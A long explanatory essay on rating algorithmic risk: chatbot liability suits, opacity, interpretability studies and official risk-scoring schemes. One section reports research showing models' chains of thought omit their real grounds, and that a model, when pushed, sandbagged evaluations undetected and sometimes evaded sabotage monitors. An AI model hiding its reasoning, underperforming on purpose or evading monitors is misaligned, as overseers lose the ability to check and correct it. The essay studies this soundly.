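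The companies dispute the allegations. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Google said that Gemini had told the Florida man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, in separate suits over a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that conversations with chatbots are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If ChatGPT is a service, product liability law generally wouldn't cover it.

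Courts have so far ruled mostly on whether and where the cases can proceed:

- In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies over her son's death go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question stayed open. The judge had accepted the label for claims about the app's design, at a stage when courts assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true.
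- In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle that case and four others. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement is not a finding of fault.
- In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request claimed wrongful death. Coordination doesn't decide whether the claims are true.
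- In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a state case over her death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that the cause of her death and the cause of his were not necessarily the same question.

None of these decisions established that a chatbot caused a death. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

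Usage figures can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide either. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 70,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A 1% change in risk would mean about 700 more or fewer deaths, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. An assessor needs to know whether a design raises or lowers the risk across all users, which a court deciding what happened to one person doesn't have to establish. Finding out would require comparing designs, and a company can do some of this before release by testing how each version responds to simulated users in crisis.

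The Soelberg case also shows a limit to opting out. A user can stop using a chatbot, but if the allegations are true, Soelberg's mother was harmed by conversations she had no part in.

### Audience size in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, places stricter duties on those with very large audiences. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate it as "very large", and the stricter duties then apply.

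A very large service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The service must examine how its recommender systems contribute to these risks, take reasonable measures against those it finds, and pay for an independent audit. It must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, so users can partly opt out. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

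In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social-media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, but the final Act left them out. The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. It subjects these systems to scrutiny because of their reach, even though each recommendation is minor and no one has to follow it.

A regulator can check audience size without knowing how often a system is wrong or how much harm an error causes. The threshold only determines who must do the assessment. Gasiola and colleagues note that the assessment still refers to the likelihood and severity of the risks.

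The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users is a poor guide to harm that falls on a few people. A companion app with three million lonely users would be far below it, but if the app seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would seriously harm 300 people. The DSA's extra duties also cover only platforms and search engines, and chatbots fit these categories awkwardly. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, but a chatbot's legal position also depends on what kind of service it is.

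## Opacity: when nobody can see why the system decided

The benefit-suspension system sends a claimant a notice that her payments have stopped, without giving a reason. The agency may know the reason and refuse to disclose it. It may disclose everything, but she may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or perhaps nobody at the agency knows the reason. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) classifies these cases as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which people use it.

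| Source of opacity | Who cannot see the reason | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Claimants, courts and outside experts, though the owner can | A duty to disclose |
| Lack of expertise | Claimants, and most caseworkers and judges | A plain explanation, or an expert working for the claimant |
| Complexity of the model | Everyone, including the developers | A simpler model, or tests of how the model behaves |

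Some of the worst cases in this field didn't depend on complexity, though it gets most of the attention. SCHUFA could have explained its credit scores but chose not to, and Robodebt's averaging was simple, easily checked arithmetic. An agency that says its model is too complex to explain could start by publishing what it does know.

Disclosure helps much less when a system is opaque because it is complex. A company could publish every number in a large neural network, and the claimant still wouldn't understand the decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for the human side of the problem. A competent engineer may also fail to understand the system, because the model has too many connections for anyone to trace, or because the developers retrain it every few weeks and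 the version under review is out of use by the time the engineer finishes.

### How not knowing leads to harm

If the agency knows only that between 0.5% and 10% of its suspensions are wrong, H could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million a year.

Ignorance alone doesn't take money from anyone. It does damage by leading the agency to the wrong choice. Say the system saves $5 million a year in salaries and the two extremes are equally likely. The expected harm is then $10.5 million, so the agency shouldn't launch. If it could find out the error rate first, it would launch in the good case, for a net gain of $4 million, and stay out in the bad one. Finding out is therefore worth $2 million on average in the first year alone. (This counts a dollar saved by the agency the same as a dollar lost by a claimant, which is generous to the agency.)

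A random audit can narrow the range even if nobody understands the model, but it is poor at finding errors that cluster in a small group. If 100 of the suspended claimants have the same rare disease and were all suspended wrongly, a random sample of 1,000 suspensions has about a 37% chance of missing all of them. If the sample includes one, it looks like an isolated mistake. A tester who could read the model might see immediately that it treats a certain medical code as proof of recovery.

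Reviewers face a different problem because they don't know what the system has already taken into account. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from American courts. COMPAS, a commercial program, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again after release. Its score leaves out how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A caseworker who hears that a claimant went into hospital last week could similarly count the stay a second time, or wrongly assume that the system has already counted it.

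Opacity also hides clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if the people who fill in the questionnaire get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake. Most of these mistakes probably change nothing, but someone who can't see which entries matter doesn't know which ones to check.

A claimant who is told only "You no longer meet the conditions" does not know what to dispute. If the notice explained that the system had counted her brother's wages as hers, she could send proof of the error the same day.

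### Opacity combined with the power to act

Wood and Rebera argue that opacity and autonomy make each other worse. In their example, security staff use an opaque system that flags possible threats, and it flags an unarmed man. Nobody could have predicted the error, because nobody knows what the system responds to. But a guard checks the video, sees no weapon and leaves the man alone. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the error may kill him, and nobody can stop the weapon if it is out of radio range.

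An agency likewise has two chances to prevent a wrong suspension. It can correct the system beforehand, if testers can tell where it goes wrong, and a caseworker can catch the mistake when it occurs. Opacity weakens the first and autonomy removes the second. Suppose that each, where it is available, prevents 80% of the errors that reach it. Of 2,000 wrong suspensions a year, this many remain:

| | A caseworker must approve | The system acts alone |
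|---|---|---|
| Testers can see how it works | 80 | 400 |
| Testers cannot see how it works | 400 | 2,000 |

Opacity adds 320 wrong suspensions when a caseworker approves each suspension and 1,600 when the system acts alone. An assessor who scored opacity and autonomy separately and added the scores would miss this difference.

The opaque system with a caseworker is probably riskier than the table shows. A caseworker who has only the system's summary, and nothing like the guard's video, is unlikely to catch 80% of its mistakes.

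Wood and Rebera hope that people with well-trained judgement and intuition will notice things about a situation that no rule covers. That suits the guard, but it is harder to see how it would help a caseworker with ten minutes per file, and Wood and Rebera themselves describe judgement as a finite resource. It also doesn't help once the system is acting where nobody can intervene.

### The FDA's test for advice to doctors

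The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a legal test that depends on the reviewer's position. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so its developer is exempt from the FDA's device rules. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current guidance on the test, dated 29 January 2026, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page lists it as final. The guidance is the agency's reading of the Act and is not binding by itself.

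The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a lab result. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. The fourth criterion, which concerns opacity, is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

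The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what their software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show which of the patient's data are missing or unusual. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary.

In one example from the guidance, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time. The program still fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables led to the recommendation. In another example, a program that ranks treatments for depression discloses its inputs but fails because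 the doctor can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match the patient.

Software for urgent decisions automatically fails the FDA's fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm would fail even if its formula were short and simple. This seems right, and it means that opacity in the FDA's sense depends partly on how much time the reviewer has. Even if the benefits agency published every rule its system uses, the system would still be opaque in practice to a caseworker with 30 seconds per file.

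Software that fails the test isn't banned, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence about its safety and effectiveness. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients remains a device however well its advice is explained.

The test is weak because it mainly covers what developers disclose, not whether doctors then catch more errors, though the FDA says some developers may need to test how people use the product. Disclosure has also become easier. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that, compared with the 2022 version, the FDA now accepts a summary of the general approach if it lets the intended user understand the basis of a recommendation.

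Generative AI may get different treatment. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's response, the paper rates a device on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, so opacity has no scale of its own.

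### Readable models or measured accuracy

If a model is too complex to read, its developers can try to explain it afterwards. Rudin thinks this is a mistake for high-stakes decisions, and that courts and hospitals should instead use models people can read.

The usual way to explain an opaque model is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree in only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Even if the two always agree, the explanation can give the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce those predictions quite well using race, and a defendant would then be told that the prediction was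 due to his race, although the original model never used it.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that comes in meaningful columns such as age or number of past offences. COMPAS, with its 130 inputs, predicts rearrest no better than a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models improved predictions by more than that, because it revealed faults in the data that the team could fix. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not come across such a task.

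In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues for judging a system by careful evidence that it is accurate and reliable for a specific use, rather than rejecting it because nobody can explain its outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both because the evidence showed that they worked. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful.

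If a readable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. The disagreement matters when accuracy differs. Suppose an opaque model gets 1% of 100,000 suspensions wrong and a readable one gets 2% wrong. If claimants and reviewers can reverse only 10% of the opaque model's 1,000 errors in time, 900 remain. The readable model makes 2,000 errors, so fewer remain only if claimants and reviewers reverse more than 55% of them in time. Few appeals offices reverse that many, so an accuracy gap this large would usually be a reason to choose the opaque model, if the accuracy figures are real.

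Researchers in a drug trial can count how many patients recovered, but a benefits agency learns of many of its errors only when somebody appeals. A suspension also has to be lawful, which depends on the reason for it as well as the result. An agency's records are mostly the kind of data on which Rudin found that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. So I think Rudin's argument is stronger for the benefit-suspension system, and London's is stronger for a program that reads cancer scans. Researchers can check that program's output against a biopsy, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains there.

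### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

Both sides of that argument tend to assume that someone who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work platform.

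Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the formula, for example that each bathroom added $350,000, and others saw only the predicted price. Some had a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. The researchers built the two models to produce matching predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how they presented the model.

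People who could see the model's two-input formula were better at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who couldn't see the formula, though following it more closely would have helped them. The model badly overpriced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because of the bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected that price less than those who couldn't.

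A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The fourth tested a likely explanation, that people were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the odd layout. The researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

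The participants were laypeople doing one simple task, and a bad guess had no consequences for them. A benefits lawyer reading a list of eligibility rules might do much better. But the fixes are easy enough for the agency to try on its own staff. It could have caseworkers note their own view of a file before they see the recommendation, and it could flag files that look unusual.

The experiments also provide a good argument for transparency. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by noticing how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms. So a readable model helped the people looking for its failures, even though it didn't help the people using it. The benefits agency may gain more from showing the model to its testers and auditors than from putting the formula on every caseworker's screen.

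Later work partly confirms and partly corrects this result. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. The citations in the CORA experiment seemed to have the same effect on physicians. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI, and found that explanations did reduce overreliance when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. By that standard, "the claimant missed a review on 3 March" is a useful explanation because a caseworker can check it in a minute, while a list of 40 weighted factors is not. In its guidance, the FDA similarly tells developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

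### What a language model's written reasoning shows

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, but it makes the system less opaque only if it reflects what produced the answer.

An AI model's written reasoning often omits what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and selected the cases where a model evidently used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning contained other grounds for the answer.

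Both models are now old, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks too hard to complete without written steps, and the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement, and deciding that a claimant looks ineligible may well be a quick judgement.

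This evidence could also get weaker as models improve. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 calling chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

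OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk mostly concerns tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its chain of thought.

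According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model run its calculations through the same layers several times without producing any text. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about competitors who might extend the method until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

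If the benefits agency used a language model, every suspension could come with a clear, polite letter of reasons. If those reasons weren't the real ones, the letter might be worse than none, because a claimant could spend weeks disproving them while the actual cause remained. The agency can test a stated reason without examining the model's internals. Suppose the letter cites a missed medical review. Staff can change the record to show that the claimant attended, leave everything else the same, and run the case again several times. If the system still suspends her, the missed review wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one, and the agency owes her a better explanation.

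## Combining the factors into a risk rating

After an agency has assessed how much authority its system has, who can stop it, how much harm an error would do and how well anyone can explain its output, it must still combine these factors into one rating. The agency's duties depend on that rating. A high rating may require a caseworker to decide every case, while a low one may let the agency launch the system soon.

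Assessors could calculate a rating from the harm formula if they knew how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors people catch. They usually don't know this before launch, so official schemes use questions that an assessor can answer from a project description. Assessors look up the rating in a grid under the US military standard, add up points under the Canadian government's scheme, and compare the system's purpose with a list under the EU's.

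### The military grid

MIL-STD-882E combines its five control categories with four levels of severity. In the 2012 text, an accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could partly disable someone for life, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause a lost working day or cost at least $100,000, and negligible if it is less severe than that.

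| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number in each cell determines how much work the engineers must do. At level 1, they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. At level 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires nothing. If engineers don't do the work required at level 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

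The first four categories all get a 4 in the last column, so authority makes no difference among them when an accident would be negligible. In the first column, authority moves the rating from 1 to 3. The harm formula works in roughly the same way, since it multiplies the power to act by what is at stake.

The playlist recommender is in category 5 and gets a 5. The benefit-suspension system is in category 1, but its severity depends on what counts as one accident. A single wrongful suspension costs $2,000, which is negligible and gives a 4. A faulty update that wrongly suspends 2,000 people on the same morning costs $4 million, which is critical and gives a 1. Counting the whole faulty update as one accident seems better, because an assessor should rate the worst accident the system could credibly cause.

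The standard was written for physical hazards. It has no entry for lost income or unfair treatment, and its grid doesn't include opacity.

### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. As of 28 May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

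| Area | Risk questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything above that at Level IV. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), systems at Levels III and IV require people to step in at specific points and a person to make the final decision. Systems at Levels I and II may decide alone.

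Under these weights, a system that gets the worst possible answer to every question about impact, the decision and the algorithm scores 52 + 8 + 15 = 75 points, or 44%, which is only Level II. To reach Level III, it also needs points for factors such as the number of its data sources or its connections to other computers. Data questions matter because bad records cause many wrong decisions, but it is hard to see why they should outweigh the effect on people.

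The 8 points that Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment allots to the type of decision don't measure how serious the decision is. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists eight categories, such as health services, social assistance and licensing, and a department can tick all that apply. Published assessments give one point for one category, so a decision on a disability benefit probably gets one point out of eight, the same as a decision on a fishing licence.

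### Two published assessments

Departments publish their completed questionnaires with the points for each answer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a tool for unemployment claims. An officer is supposed to recalculate the benefit when new information about a claim arrives. About 300,000 such tasks arise each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The tool predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the files for which the tool predicts no change, with random spot checks by staff and a full recalculation if the claimant asks.

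The tool scored 30 points on version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire and was rated Level I. That version appears to match the older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, the score was 24%, just under the limit for Level I.

Of the 30 points, 18 came from the questions on data. Nine came from impact, but any system would get at least seven of those, because each graded question gives at least one point. The other two were for partial automation, meaning that the system supports an officer. That label understates how automated the process is, because the tool's predictions let the department close files that no officer has recalculated.

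In its answers, the department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they are people who have lost their jobs. It also said that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but answered "No" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions. The algorithm is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees and is usually hard to interpret.

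A different answer to either question would probably have changed the level. In another assessment on the same version, a "yes" on vulnerability was worth three points. Three more points here would have brought the total to 33, or 26%, which is Level II. At that level, the department must get an expert review and explain each denial to the person concerned.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a system that helps staff clear a backlog of pay problems among government employees. The system looks up rules and suggests what to do, and the staff make every decision. Even so, it scored 54 points. The department's planned safeguards earned 38 of the 46 available mitigation points, which cut the score to 46 and left the system at Level II.

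The pay assistant, which only advises, got a higher level than a tool that lets files close without a recalculation. This is partly because one department called public servants with pay problems vulnerable, while the other did not say the same of the unemployed. It is also partly because the pay assistant got 31 points for its data, including four because it can process images and videos.

Raw points are comparable only within the same version of the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another employment-insurance tool list a Level II rating with only 27 points, so the maximum must have been different. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how the Treasury Board team has repeatedly revised both the questions and the scoring.

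### What autonomy and opacity are worth in points

Neither department chose full automation or admitted that its algorithm was hard to explain, so their assessments don't show the points for those answers. Readers can work them out, at least approximately, from the totals.

The older edition gives the impact area a maximum of 42 points. Three yes-or-no questions account for 10 of them: whether the system exercises judgement (4), whether it does something no person would otherwise do (2), and whether a different part of the organisation uses it (4). Seven graded questions cover reversibility, duration and five kinds of impact. Each has four steps, the first worth one point and the second worth two. If this pattern continues, the seven questions add up to a maximum of 28 points. That leaves 42 − 10 − 28 = 4 points for full automation, two more than for partial automation.

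The points for opacity are simpler to work out. The algorithm area had two questions, one on trade secrets and one on whether the process is hard to explain, and a maximum of six points. If the questions carry equal weight, each is worth three points.

By this reckoning, removing the caseworker adds two points out of 126. Drawing data from several sources adds four.

The answers can also hide how much authority a system has and how opaque it is. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers a tool that approves the eligibility of routine work-permit applications by itself. An officer still screens each applicant on other grounds and makes the final decision, so the department reported partial automation. The department also withholds the tool's rules from the public to prevent gaming, but it answered "No" to the trade-secret question and got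 no points for opacity.

### The invented systems on the Canadian scale

The current page lists the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the two hypothetical systems have to be scored with version 0.10.0. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2024) limits the scheme to systems that make administrative decisions or help an officer make them. A playlist recommender would fall outside it, but scoring one as if a federal department ran the music service is still useful for comparison.

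| Area | Maximum | Playlist recommender | Benefit-suspension system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 42 | 9 | 27 |
| Data | 44 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 126 | 27 | 61 |
| Level | | I (21%) | II (48%) |

The benefit system scores 27 impact points if its economic impact is rated very high, its impact on health and dignity is rated high, and its effects last for years and are difficult to reverse. Even with these severe answers, it is rated Level II, which allows it to stop payments without a caseworker.

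The result is close to the Level III boundary, though. Two more questions, on major effects on staff and on barriers for people with disabilities, probably deserve a "yes". All three departments above answered "no" to both, so their scores don't show how many points a "yes" adds. If the two together add at least four, the system reaches Level III and a person must make the final decision. Whether claimants get a human decision could then depend on how many caseworkers the agency plans to replace, which is a poor basis for protecting claimants.

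The 2025 revision improves some of this. It drops the yes-or-no question about whether the stakes are very high and adds a graded one about what happens to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks. It also includes a question about whether the algorithm keeps learning during use.

### Unknown answers and the 15% deduction

The questionnaire tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the benefits agency has never studied how long the effects of a suspension last, how reversible they are, or whether its algorithm is hard to explain, its score falls from 61 to 54. Tran and colleagues, writing about weapons software, instead recommend assuming full autonomy until the analysis supports something lower.

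There is a case for the Canadian rule, because departments first fill in the questionnaire when design begins and many answers don't exist yet. Giving every missing answer the highest score would put almost any early project near the top. But departments complete the questionnaire again before launch, when missing answers are much harder to excuse. Missing answers could therefore get the lowest score in the first round and the highest in the second. The 2025 text moves partly in this direction by offering "unsure" as an answer to two questions about training data and requiring an explanation.

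Outsiders have few ways to spot a convenient answer to a risk question. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 questions ask for a long written explanation.

The deduction for mitigation causes a different problem because it is all or nothing. A department takes 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing if it earns less. In the current version, it needs 62 of the 77 points. A system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III and stays there with 61 mitigation points. One more mitigation point lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, and moves it to Level II, where it no longer needs a person to make the final decision. In version 0.10.0, a department could earn one mitigation point simply by publishing how it tests its data for bias.

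*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects that no evidence supports either threshold. A smooth deduction would remove the jump, but someone would still have to show that the safeguards reduce harm by the amount deducted.

### The EU list

Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers most of the same factors when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III. A new use must pose at least as much risk as one already listed. Article 7(2) requires the Commission to weigh the size and reversibility of the harm, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that might cause harm, and how far people depend on the outcome.

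The Act does not allow the Commission to treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If someone is evicted, for example, back pay would not count as a correction. The Commission must also consider the system's likely benefits, which neither the military grid nor the Canadian score includes. The list of criteria omits opacity, which the Act covers later through transparency duties.

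Once a use is on the list, a system's intended purpose determines its category, so the benefit-suspension system is high-risk and the playlist recommender is not. A provider can predict the category without estimating anything, but a careful agency gets the same category as a reckless one.

### Two proposals for AI agents

Two frameworks from July 2026 try to rate agents, whose tools and authority vary far more than those of a benefits program. The top tier in the framework by Liu and colleagues takes in any agent with a single 3 on its twelve dimensions, or with the highest autonomy level. The other two tiers work as follows:

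- Medium if the highest dimension scores 2, or if the average is at least 1.5.
- Low if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The average score is meant to separate medium risk from low, but it can't. An agent can average 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and that score already makes it medium risk. Apart from the autonomy rules, the highest single score determines the tier.

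This puts almost every possible combination of scores in the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345 are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but many ordinary products have at least one 3. A "public-facing" system gets a 3 for the scale of potential harm, and a system with long-term memory gets a 3 for what it retains. If an assessor treats the playlist recommender as a decision-support system, one of the framework's seven types, it is high risk on both counts and gets the same rating as the benefit-suspension system.

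A company that screens its own agents might accept this, since a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. But if nearly every agent is rated high risk, the company can no longer use the tier to decide which one to examine first. Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example, which can show how the scoring works but not whether high-tier agents cause more harm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a score for banks. It has three components. Impact, I, runs from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that can trade or decide on credit without confirmation. Autonomy, A, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The third component measures tools:

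T = min(Σ wₛ × nₛ, Tₘₐₓ)

Here nₛ is the number of tools in severity class s, wₛ is the weight of that class, and Tₘₐₓ is a cap on tool points. Without the cap, tools can outweigh all the other factors. Suppose a bank adds I, A and uncapped tool points, with one point for a search tool and ten for a trading tool. A harmless research agent with 40 search tools scores 1 + 1 + 40 = 42, while an autonomous trading agent with one tool scores only 10 + 5 + 10 = 25. If the bank caps tool points at 10, the research agent falls to 12 and the trading agent stays at 25. Narayanan and Nagaraj calibrate their combined score so that tools alone can never lift an agent into a higher tier, and they prove this.

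The benefit-suspension system would score about 10 for impact and 5 for autonomy, and the playlist recommender about 1 for each. If a caseworker had to sign every suspension, the benefit system's autonomy score would fall to 1. Its impact score would also fall, to about 5, because the scale gives that value to recommendations for a human decision-maker. The same signature requirement therefore lowers both scores, even if caseworkers sign nearly every suspension.

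The validation is a simulation with 17 agents. When one important agent failed its checks, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that this containment follows from how they built the system. The simulation is a useful check on the software, but it can't show that agents with higher scores lose banks more money.

### Changing one factor at a time

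The schemes differ most clearly when one feature of the benefit-suspension system changes and the rest stay the same. Four variants are enough:

- *Advice only*: a caseworker must sign each suspension, but signs 95% of the wrong ones.
- *Effective review*: the system acts after a two-week hold, during which an independent office catches 80% of the errors.
- *Clear reasons*: each notice gives the true reason, and this lets 30% of wrongly suspended claimants prove the mistake in time.
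- *Trivial stakes*: the system uses the same records in the same way, but stops a free magazine instead of a benefit. Each error costs $1.

Ratings marked with an asterisk come from applying a scheme's rules to a fictional system, and no official body has confirmed them. The two unmarked ratings follow examples in the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Version | Yearly harm | Military grid (1 is strictest) | Canada, version 0.10.0 | EU AI Act | Liu and colleagues |
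|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $4,000,000 | 1* | 61, Level II* | High-risk | High* |
| Advice only | $3,800,000 | 4* | 59, Level II* | High-risk | High* |
| Effective review | $800,000 | 2* | 61, Level II* | High-risk* | High* |
| Clear reasons | $2,800,000 | 1* | 58, Level II* | High-risk* | High* |
| Trivial stakes | $2,000 | 4* | 42, Level II* | Not high-risk* | High* |

The EU list distinguishes between an income and a magazine, which is the most important distinction here, but leaves out the others. Canada's score moves in the right direction for three of the four changes, but never enough to change the level, mainly because the magazine system still gets 20 points for its data. Effective review would earn mitigation points, but these change the score only if the agency earns enough others to reach 80%.

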